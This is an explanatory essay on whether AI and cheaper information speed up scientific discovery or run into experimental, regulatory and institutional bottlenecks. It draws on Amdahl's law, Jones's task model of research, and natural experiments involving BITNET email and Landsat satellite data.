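# Whether cheaper information and simulation speed up discovery or run into experimental bottlenecks

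## What counts as a bottleneck in research, and what is in dispute

Scientific research combines thinking and computing with work on physical things such as cells, animals, patients, alloys and engines. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made much of the thinking and computing cheap. Language models summarise the literature, write analysis code and propose hypotheses, and specialised models predict the shapes of proteins. Laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval have not become cheaper at the same rate, and neither has hands-on skill, which people learn mostly by practice. Economists of science have not settled how much faster discovery will become as a result, and forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy depend heavily on the answer.

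A bottleneck in research is a step that limits total output, so speeding up the other steps helps little. AI is the latest of several information shocks, which are sudden drops in the time or money needed to communicate, find data or make predictions. Economists can check their theories against the history of earlier shocks, including email, the web and public genome databases.

### One project from question to use

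Suppose a university group suspects that one protein drives a scarring disease of the lungs and wants a drug to block it. The group starts with a question and published papers, settles on an idea about how a molecule might block the protein, and designs experiments to test it. The next stage is physical testing, which here means any check that needs matter, an instrument, an animal or a patient rather than computation alone. The group tests molecules on cells, then on mice, and a company later tests the best one on patients. Finally, a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

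AI helps most near the start of a research project. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divide a biomedical project into nine stages, from reading to publication, and class only one, carrying out the experiments, as physical. In the studies they collected, an AI system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, a job that human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours, but a robotic chemistry system took 72 hours to make a set of 20 compounds that took 120 hours by hand. Some automated laboratories achieved much larger speedups, mostly by running many samples in parallel around the clock.

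How researchers use AI fits this pattern. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by the economics team at the AI company Anthropic, classifies about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that researchers used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and hardly at all for the fifth of tasks least suited to AI, which includes most physical work.

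Some of the lung project's delays occur outside the lab. The group waits 12 to 18 months for grant money, the biologist Blekhman estimates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, assuming the application is funded. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. They also cite a study that put peer review at 17 weeks, even though a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. A model that drafts the review in a minute would save those six hours, but most of the 17-week wait would remain unless the journal also changed how it works.

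### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering turns this into arithmetic. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a share p of the time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If one part of a project takes up a share p of the total time and is made s times as fast, the overall speedup S cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. Suppose a three-year project consists of one year of thinking and two years of everything else. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would still take two years, so it would run only 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the part that isn't sped up took no more than a tenth of the original time.

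People who apply the law get very different answers because they use different values of p. The aerospace engineer Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation, which gives a speedup of about 1.4 even with perfect AI. In Blekhman's example, literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project, which caps the speedup at about 1.05. At the other end, eight senior biomedical researchers told Hebenstreit and colleagues about projects they had led, in which cognitive work took 73% of the time, or 52 months out of an average of 72. Removing those 52 months would leave 20, a speedup of 3.6.

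These figures measure different things. Blekhman's example covers two stages, while Hebenstreit and colleagues count eight as cognitive. Their eight include ethics approval and publication, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people, so 73% is probably too high an estimate of the time that faster thinking alone can save. But 5% is too low, because it leaves out data analysis, which the eight researchers ranked among the slowest stages.

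Hebenstreit and colleagues also worked through a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, that no machine can shorten. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2× faster | Laboratory work 25× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
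| Thinking as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2× faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If thinking became 100 times faster and the laboratory stayed the same, the project would go about three times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would also require robots that do the compressible bench work 25 times faster, and the three months that cannot be shortened would then make up 83% of the remaining time. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the best results on narrow tasks, and most of the eight researchers thought them too high for designing experiments, running them and generating hypotheses. The panel is small, but the assumption of three fixed months matters more, because a study of ageing mice or a three-month follow-up of patients would take at least that long by itself.

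Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of steps. Better thinking can remove steps or let one good experiment replace five poor ones, which changes p. Economists' task models capture some of this because a strong stage in them can partly make up for a weak one.

### Latency and throughput

The calculations so far are about latency, the calendar time one project takes from start to finish. A field also has a throughput, the number of successful projects it finishes per year. Suppose a laboratory has room for 20 mouse studies a year, each study lasts six months, and one candidate drug in 20 works. The laboratory gets one success a year. If a model picks better candidates, so that one in five works, the laboratory gets four successes a year, even though each study still takes six months.

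Many reported accelerations are gains in throughput. One automated chemistry system in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day per experiment, a chemist working by hand would need nearly a year. This roughly fortyfold gain does not require any single reaction to finish sooner. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, connects this to Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, in which people use extra capacity to do more work in the same time rather than finish a fixed job earlier. Liang expects AI to multiply routine work in this way and to do much less for exploration at the frontier.

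Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the one before. Ten successive rounds of six-month studies take five years, however many other studies run alongside. Unless the studies themselves get shorter, the only way to finish sooner is to need fewer rounds, which good predictions can make possible. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them, but that its accuracy depends on real-world measurements. When candidates are easy to generate and test slots are scarce, the ranking of candidates determines which ones are tested. Progress then depends heavily on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's or model's ranking of candidates matches their performance in the real setting.

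### Telling whether discovery has sped up

The number of papers published is a poor measure of whether discovery is speeding up. Blekhman notes that AI makes papers easier to produce without making knowledge easier to produce. A researcher who no longer spends a day a week on writing can publish more from the same experiments. The count also depends on what is treated as one result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that, according to DeBardeleben, fall into 372 families of results, so counting manuscripts gives nearly twice the number that counting families does. A better measure is research productivity, meaning useful results per unit of research input. Researchers can approximate it by counting drugs that reach patients or designs that go into use, but these arrive years after the work that led to them.

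A good measure still does not show what caused a change. For that, economists look for natural experiments, real events that changed conditions for some researchers and not others. Say half of a country's universities get access to a new database and the other half have to wait three years. Over those three years, useful results per laboratory rise from 10 to 16 at the universities with access and from 10 to 13 at those without. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the database with six extra results. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the rise that happened anyway:

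(16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3

The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the database. If the government gave access first to universities that were already improving faster, the estimated effect of the database will include improvement that it didn't cause.

A shared bottleneck can also make the comparison overstate the database's benefit. Suppose all the universities compete for time on the same few instruments, and those with the database write stronger proposals and win slots from the rest. The comparison then shows a sizeable gain, but part of it is a transfer from the universities without the database, and the country runs the same number of experiments as before.

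### The dispute

The boldest well-known forecast for biology is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, a "compressed 21st century". He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The model would have no body but could direct laboratory robots and human technicians.

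Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a broad new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Amodei thinks talent limits them more than experiments do, because the same few people make them repeatedly, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei thinks a tenfold rate is a reasonable guess, because most such discoveries don't depend on one another and many could be made in parallel. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a list of famous successes leaves out the clever ideas that failed at the bench, which makes ideas look scarcer than tests.

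Amodei does take bottlenecks seriously, and names five limits on what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own rate and many experiments have to follow one another
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead
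- constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around them, such as replacing animal experiments with cell experiments. Some minimum number of experimental rounds remains, which is why Amodei is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in a single year but open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. These positions are consistent if AI can greatly increase the amount of research done in a given period but cannot shorten a series of experiments below some minimum time. On trials, Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work and therefore need huge studies. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and several rounds of about a year each would fit in a decade.

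Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since gone further. In December 2026 he said that one year of research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with computing power as the bottleneck, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. But he accepted that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval. Both men run companies that sell the technology.

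Sceptics reply that experiments, trials and institutions determine how fast research moves. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) stressed human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints. In biomedicine, Blekhman points to mouse colonies that take many months to breed, patients who take years to recruit, and contracts that pass back and forth between university lawyers. Blekhman's best example is the start-up Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules designs drugs with AI, and Blekhman credits the speed to an in-house animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. The example supports the sceptics' view that AI alone is not enough to speed up research, but it also shows that a company with money and a reason to hurry can shorten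 delays that looked fixed.

DeBardeleben makes the sceptical case while assuming, as Amodei does, AI that beats people at nearly everything a computer can do. DeBardeleben concedes that such AI would also make it easier to choose experiments and check results, but argues that it still could not supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority of an institution that answers for the consequences.

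Amodei and Blekhman disagree partly because they are discussing different things. Blekhman is judging present tools inside present universities, and expects substantial gains once institutions change. Amodei is describing a far stronger system, so the modest effects of current tools do not refute his forecast. They still disagree about how quickly the slow stages of research will speed up, and whether cheap intelligence will be the cause.

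That difference largely determines takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to transforming technology and the economy. If physical tests continue at their present pace, new medicines, materials and machines would still take years to spread widely even after AI equaled the best scientists. Governments would have time to watch and adapt, but patients would wait longer for cures. If the slow stages soon speed up, a century's worth of change could arrive within a decade, before most laws and institutions had adapted. AI research has a similar problem because its experiments run on scarce chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that there is a good chance AI systems could improve AI software at an accelerating rate without being held back by chips until late in the process.

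## Economic models of research as a set of linked tasks

Amdahl's law considers only the time taken by a fixed list of steps. A laboratory also has a budget, and when one step gets cheaper, the laboratory can spend the savings on the others. Economists' models of automation in factories and offices can account for this. These models split work into tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and calculate how total output changes when machines take over more tasks or get better at the ones they already do.

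In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies the method to research. His model gives the rate at which some outcome improves for a given research budget. The outcome could be as narrow as survival with one heart condition or as broad as productivity across the economy. "Machines" covers all the equipment in a laboratory, from microscopes and centrifuges to AI. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ, which measures how far high productivity at one task can make up for low productivity at another.

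The model takes an average of the output of all the tasks, and θ sets the kind of average:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ across all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is how much of a task the laboratory completes. In an example with two equally important tasks, both start at 1, and a machine raises one to 100 while the other stays at 1.

| θ | Kind of average | One task at 100 | One task at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
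| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero in research, so that weak tasks count for more than strong ones. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the transcript of a talk, he says that a student who gets 98% of the answers right on an exam has done very well, because the marks add up, but a rocket with 2% of its systems failing doesn't fly.

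### Perfect machines on their present tasks

Suppose AI takes over no new tasks, but machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do. In Jones's model the rate of progress then rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

In this formula, s is the machine share of research spending, not the speedup factor it stood for in Amdahl's law. Jones sets s at about 1/3 because labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics. With θ = −1, b is 1/2, so infinitely good machines would multiply the rate of progress by (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

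The 2.25-fold speedup is the product of two 1.5-fold speedups with different causes. In a 36-week project, for example, machine tasks might take 12 weeks and a third of the money, and human tasks the other 24 weeks and the rest of the money. The shares of time and money match when θ = −1 and the laboratory has divided its budget in the best way. Perfect machines finish their 12 weeks of work instantly, so the project takes 24 weeks and goes 1.5 times as fast, which is the speedup given by Amdahl's law. The machines also work for free, which frees a third of the budget. Moving that money to the human tasks raises spending on them by half and shortens the remaining 24 weeks to 16, which is the second 1.5-fold speedup.

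The second gain depends on extra money shortening the remaining work. It often can when that work is preparing samples or interviewing patients, because the laboratory can hire more people. If the 24 weeks are spent waiting for tumours to grow in mice, extra money does not shorten the wait and the speedup stays at 1.5. If 12 weeks are waiting and 12 are bench work, the laboratory could spend all the freed money on doubling the bench staff and finish that part in six weeks. The project would then take 18 weeks, half the original time. Jones's formula therefore overstates the fall in latency when experiments have to wait for biological processes. It is a better guide to throughput, since a laboratory with spare money can study more mice at once, provided that it has the space and trained staff.

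Jones also considers a case in which AI can do only half of the machine tasks. Much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which would still cost money however intelligent AI became. In this case, the factor drops to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

A 44% gain would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose by about that proportion, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be 50 times today's. Under his formula, though, a one-time improvement in AI would not keep growth at 2.6% for that long. He cites evidence from Bloom and colleagues (2020) that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If so, the gain is largest at the start and fades unless AI keeps improving or research budgets keep growing.

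### When AI takes over human tasks

The limits loosen quickly once AI starts doing work that people do now. If people keep only a fraction ρ of their present tasks and infinitely capable machines do everything else, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(ρ × (1 − s))^(−1/b)

With θ = −1 and s = 1/3, the ceiling is 4 if AI automates 25% of human tasks and 225 if it automates 90%. The next table shows how many times faster progress becomes. It uses Jones's full formula, which also covers machines of finite ability, and his assumption that machines do half of all research tasks today.

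| Human tasks AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10× as productive | 100× as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

The gains are large only when AI is both very good and able to do a wide range of research tasks. Jones's starting values imply that machines do their present tasks at about a quarter of what people would cost. Handing 90% of human work to machines at that same advantage only doubles progress. Making AI more intelligent without automating more tasks also achieves little, as the top row shows.

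For Jones, "transformative" AI means a tenfold rise in the rate of progress, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did to economic growth. With θ = −1, AI would have to take over at least 53% of present human research tasks to achieve this, however capable it is. The machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as now if they took over 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%. Jones applies this to Amodei's forecast of millions of AI geniuses working in parallel. He concludes that the geniuses would not bring a tenfold acceleration if more than half of human research tasks have to happen away from a computer.

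The threshold of one half is probably too low for laboratory science because it is calculated as if all machines, including telescopes and the buildings that house them, became infinitely productive. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the maximum gain when AI takes over 90% of human tasks falls from 225-fold to 18-fold, and a tenfold gain requires AI to take over 78%. If instead the only restriction is that money cannot reduce the calendar time the remaining work takes, the maximum gain at 90% is 15-fold, and a tenfold gain requires 85%. With both restrictions, a single project could never go more than six times as fast, even if AI did every task that people do now.

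These are extreme cases, since spending more money can usually save some time, but they show how much the large multiples depend on assumptions about equipment and waiting. Those assumptions matter much less in pure mathematics or software design, where Jones expects that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously because thinking makes up nearly all the work.

Faster research in a few fields would also have a limited effect on the whole economy. Jones argues that slowly improving sectors hold back overall growth just as slow tasks hold back a project. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this effect across the economy.

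### Estimates of the bottleneck parameter

All of these ceilings depend on θ. With s = 1/3, machines that did their present tasks perfectly would speed up progress by a factor of 1.8 at θ = −2, 2.25 at −1, 3.4 at −1/2 and 86 at −0.1. At zero or above, there is no ceiling. However strong the bottlenecks, the factor never falls below 1.5, because the laboratory can always spend the freed money on something else. The ceiling therefore changes little with θ near −1 but rises steeply as θ approaches zero.

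Jones's main evidence is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how team members' abilities combine into the team's result in hundreds of fields of science and invention. θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1, which means that a weak member lowers a team's result more than a strong one raises it.

This is evidence of bottlenecks, but it comes from differences between people, and Jones uses it to predict what happens when machines improve without limit. A strong and a weak co-author differ far less than a task that takes no time and one that takes two years. People also choose their co-authors and can make up for each other's weaknesses, while lab equipment such as an incubator can do neither. The same θ may hold for machines, but the 2019 study did not test that.

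Jones also argues, less formally, that many projects fail completely if one critical step fails, which implies a θ of zero or below. He also points to tasks that machines have already improved vastly. Doing the matrix arithmetic for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists do not understand the economy millions of times faster than they used to.

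That example is weaker evidence of bottlenecks than it looks, because a disappointing response to a huge improvement may also mean that the task was a small part of the work. Cutting a calculation from a lifetime to a minute is a speedup of roughly 30 million times. If such arithmetic had a weight of 5% in economic research, a geometric average of the tasks would have risen only about 2.4 times, even though a geometric average has no ceiling.

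Two studies of computing show how open the question is. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, assumed σ = 1 between computing power and scientists, which is the case with no ceiling, and then tested how much their results depended on that assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from the spending of AI companies in two ways. With total research computing as the input alongside researchers, σ was 2.58, so companies could easily substitute chips for people. With the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra large experiments. Both estimates come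 from the same kind of company data, but they imply either no bottleneck or a total one, depending on what is counted as an experiment.

A θ of −1 is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but little evidence supports it. The evidence that most laboratory research has some bottleneck is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of θ.

### Fewer experiments instead of faster ones

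The calculations so far hold the list of tasks fixed, but a laboratory with better predictions can redesign its research to need fewer experiments.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build a model in which this can happen. Their example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The team comes up with a question, then an idea about what kind of molecule might work, then a specific design, and finally it tests the design. Productivity at the four stages multiplies:

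ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here ω is scientific productivity, α is the chance that the team finds a question in a given period, and β measures how well the team turns existing knowledge into ideas. γ is the probability that a molecule the team picks for testing works, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can run per period.

AI makes the most difference to γ. Suppose that one molecule in 1,000 works and the team picks at random, so γ is 1/1,000. An AI model trained on earlier successes might concentrate the search on promising candidates and raise γ to 1/20. The expected number of tests is 1/γ, so it would fall from 1,000 to 20, though each test would take as long as before. Agrawal and colleagues also let AI raise δ, for instance through laboratory robots, but a team can gain a lot from a higher γ without buying robots.

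Because the stages multiply, doubling any one of them doubles output, and there is no general ceiling like the one Jones finds. Each stage still has a limit, since γ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If one candidate in 20 works today, better choices can improve that stage at most 20-fold. If half already work, even perfect prediction only doubles the yield. Better prediction therefore helps most early in a search, where nearly all candidates fail, and least in a late test that good candidates usually pass.

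The two models are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In Jones's terms, choosing candidates better makes physical testing more productive, because the same spending yields more successes. Suppose testing takes half of the spending on human tasks, and AI makes each test four times as likely to succeed. The ceiling for perfect machines then rises from 2.25 to 4, even though people still carry out all the tests. The objection therefore undermines Jones's particular numbers, but the remaining physical tests still limit progress.

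*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research and assumes that each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. In Jones's formula with θ = −1, halving that share quadruples the ceiling, so a steady decline in the share would eventually raise the ceiling above any fixed level. How soon depends on μ, which no one has estimated well for laboratory science.

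The list of tasks can also grow. In a published comment on Jones's model, Bronwyn Hall (2025) argues, by Jones's account, that new tools can create new tasks for people, which limits the share that machines end up doing. Hall's example is particle physics, where computers transformed some of the most important tasks but people still do a large share of the important work. This is a serious problem for any forecast that considers only which of today's tasks AI can do. For example, an AI system that proposes thousands of plausible materials creates work for the chemists who have to make and measure them.

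Predictions can also reduce the number of experiments only if they are right, and Agrawal and colleagues describe a case in which critics doubted that they were. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said that the selected materials had problems binding carbon dioxide, and one wished that the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A co-author replied that the project aimed to try more sophisticated methods and find new challenges, not to identify materials conclusively. That is a fair defence of the research, but if the critics were right, a laboratory that used the list to decide what to make would have gained little. In the economic model, γ is the true success rate, and a high simulation score raises it only to the extent that the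 simulation predicts real results.

Agrawal and colleagues use three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for when AI is likely to solve a design problem: a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train on. Designing a molecule that binds to a known protein can meet all three. Finding out whether blocking that protein helps patients often doesn't meet the third, because there are few comparable attempts to learn from, and predictions are then poor at the stage where tests take longest.

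Their model assumes that human judgement will stay hard for AI to match for about the next ten years, which may not hold. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles that they cite, the best AI systems rose from low single digits at its launch in 2025 to 54% by January 2026, compared with 60% for individual people. A puzzle test is a narrow measure of scientific judgement, but if AI does take over more of the judging, the remaining limits in the model are how many tests a laboratory can run and how often they succeed.

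## Natural experiments with email, the internet and open data

Economists can use task models to predict how much research would speed up if information were easier to get, but they first have to assume how strong the bottlenecks are. They can measure some of the effects directly by studying earlier changes in access to information. Email is a well-studied case because American universities got it at different times.

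### How BITNET spread

The most widely used academic network of the 1980s was BITNET ("Because It's There Network"). Ira Fuchs and Greydon Freeman started it in 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. It carried email, files and real-time messages, and its most popular feature was its almost 3,000 mailing lists, including one for organic chemists. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, count three American universities on the network in 1981, 133 in 1985 and 365 in 1990. BITNET closed in 1996, after the internet overtook it.

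This gradual spread allows a difference-in-differences comparison, with universities that joined in 1988, say, as the comparison group for those that joined in 1984. The comparison would mislead if universities joined because their research was about to grow quickly. That probably wasn't the usual reason, because directors of computing centres made the decision rather than scientists. Cost also mattered, since each new member had to lease a phone line to an existing one, and longer lines cost more.

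### Who gained from email

In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied collaboration between electrical engineers at 270 American universities. For all 36,315 possible pairs of universities, they checked whether the two had published a paper together in any of seven leading journals in each year from 1981 to 1991. Once both universities had joined BITNET, the chance of a joint paper rose by about 40%, after allowing for changes in research spending and in the number of doctorates and postdoctoral researchers. The chance didn't change when only one had joined, which makes sense because the network needs a user at each end. Joint papers did not become more common in the years before both had joined, but began to rise a year afterward and rose substantially in the following two years.

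Middle-ranked universities gained the most, as Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) also report in the published version. The chance of a joint paper between a top-ranked and a middle-ranked university rose by 133%. The effect was several times larger when the two were near each other, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area, so email seems to have complemented meetings more than it replaced them. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers divided the work, so that a rich university could run the lasers and send the data to a partner for analysis. If so, email let more people work on the results without making experiments any cheaper.

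The seven journals did not publish more papers over the decade, so when middle-ranked universities placed more papers in them, other authors placed fewer. The 40% therefore does not measure how much more engineering research got done. Agrawal and Goldfarb accept this, and claim only that BITNET changed which universities took part.

Life scientists are a closer match for the lung project described earlier, since many of them depend on laboratory experiments. Ding, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,114 of them at 314 institutions over 25 years. They found that BITNET increased the number of papers and new co-authors a scientist had. The gains were larger for women and for scientists outside elite institutions. The University of Missouri–St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked,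 reported that publications rose by 18% at the lowest-ranked institutions relative to the highest-ranked, and by 12% for women relative to men (UMSL, 2011). Anne Winkler, one of those two researchers, thought women gained more because household duties kept them from travelling to the conferences where scientists meet collaborators.

The average effect is less certain than the published abstract suggests. An earlier version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (2009), used a larger sample of 3,771 scientists at 430 institutions and found no significant effect on the average scientist's output. Output rose by 17% at universities ranked 26th to 50th and by 6% at those below, but not at the top 25. Only scientists at the top 25 began publishing in more prestigious journals. The average impact factor of the journals they published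 in (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) rose by 11%. According to Ding and colleagues, *The diffusion of IT in higher education* (Winkler, Levin and Stephan, 2010), a related study of life scientists, also found only limited evidence of a gain.

Both versions do report that scientists outside the elite gained more papers. But the timing of adoption was far from random. Nearly all of the top 25 institutions joined BITNET within about five years, while only half of those outside the top 50 had joined by 1990. At the lower ranks, the study therefore partly compares universities that joined with universities that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

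### From papers to patents

Because email could have led to more papers without producing anything that people use, Wernsdorf and colleagues counted university patents by inventors living within 15 miles of a campus. They compared areas where the local university had joined BITNET with areas where it would join later. Joining added 0.3 patents a year per 100,000 residents, about 34% of the average around connected universities. But many universities had hardly any patents, and a statistical model better suited to such data gives an increase of about 11%.

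Almost all of the increase came from patents that cite scientific papers, or that cite other patents which do, while patents further from science did not increase. Newly formed teams accounted for more than half of the extra patents, and joint patents between BITNET universities, which had been rare, rose about sevenfold. A general boom in the area would probably have raised patents further from science too, so this pattern is good evidence that the network was responsible. The evidence from local companies is weaker, because Wernsdorf and colleagues found no significant rise in patents by company inventors without university ties, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the universities'.

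The average patent from a connected university also became less influential, receiving about 13% fewer citations in the five years after filing. This may be because easier collaboration made weaker projects worth trying, rather than because inventors did worse work. Whether the total value of the patents rose depends on how much their number grew. Using the method that gives 34% growth, Wernsdorf and colleagues find that patents weighted by citations also increased. If the number grew by only 11%, the fall in citations per patent would roughly cancel out the increase.

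Company laboratories gained less from the internet in the 1990s. In *From Wires to Partners*, Forman and van Zeebroeck (2012) studied industrial research teams between 1992 and 1998. Firms with basic internet access produced more patents by teams spread over several sites, but no more by single-site teams or lone inventors. The internet helped distant colleagues work together, but there is little sign that it made individual inventors more productive. Wernsdorf and colleagues think BITNET had a larger effect because it probably reduced communication costs more.

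### Cheaper satellite images

BITNET made it easier to discuss and share research, but scientists still had to collect their data. A change to Landsat in 1995 made the data themselves cheaper. Landsat, a NASA satellite programme, has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited scientists from sharing images. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study compared three places at two dates, so its six images would have cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

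In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) identified the places studied in about 24,000 papers that used or mentioned Landsat. The number of papers grew little under the private operator and rapidly after 1995, but environmental science was growing anyway. To isolate the effect of access, they compared areas that had many good images with areas where clouds and technical faults had left far fewer, because cheap access should matter most where there are plenty of images to buy. After 1995, the number of papers about well-covered areas rose threefold relative to poorly covered ones. The number of highly cited papers rose sixfold, though from a very low base. Wider access therefore doesn't inevitably lower average quality, even though Wernsdorf and colleagues found such a fall in patents.

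Much of the growth came from scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries, many of whom studied places near home that others had ignored. Papers by newcomers were 15% more likely than papers by earlier Landsat users to cover a place that no Landsat study had covered before. One group in China used the images to track a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan. These findings about who joined and what they studied are descriptive and don't come from the comparison between well-covered and poorly covered areas. The spread of research in China and elsewhere would have brought in some of the newcomers anyway.

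The threefold gain is one of the largest effects that economists have found for cheaper information. A satellite had already taken the Landsat pictures at government expense, but their price and the ban on sharing them kept most scientists from using them. Removing those two obstacles removed the bottleneck. Genetic databases also hold real measurements, whereas protein structures predicted by AI are estimates that may still need checking in a laboratory. The Landsat result therefore shows what happens when observations become cheap, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from AI predictions in a field that is short of observations. The result is also weak evidence of how much science gained overall, because some of the new users might otherwise have done equally good work with other data.

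Free data can still be hard to use. Landsat images have been free online since 2008, and downloads rose substantially as a result, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. But at a workshop on low-cost air-pollution sensors, most participants said they lacked the technical knowledge or computing capacity to combine satellite data with their own readings. The workshop report, *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles for deploying PM2.5*, adds that scientists in wealthy countries still do most of the research that combines the two. Cloud services have since lowered the computing barrier, as *Satellite Remote Sensing of Alpine Vegetation Dynamics* notes, and AI that writes analysis code may well lower the skill barrier too.

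### Falling research productivity in the same decades

These gains coincided with a long decline in research productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as the growth research produces divided by the number of researchers, which they estimate from research spending and skilled workers' wages. They find that it has fallen by about 5% a year across the US economy since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years. In the best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in the productivity of medical research and research on crop yields.

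Email and the web could have sped up discovery even while research productivity fell, because their benefit may have been smaller than the decline from other causes. Suppose that research productivity would fall by 5% a year without email, and that email raises it once by 20%. Starting from 100, productivity would be about 60 after ten years without email and about 72 with it. Anyone who saw only the national figures would see a fall from 100 to 72, and could not tell that it would have been worse without email. A single 20% gain offsets less than four years of decline, so offsetting the trend permanently would take a steady supply of such gains.

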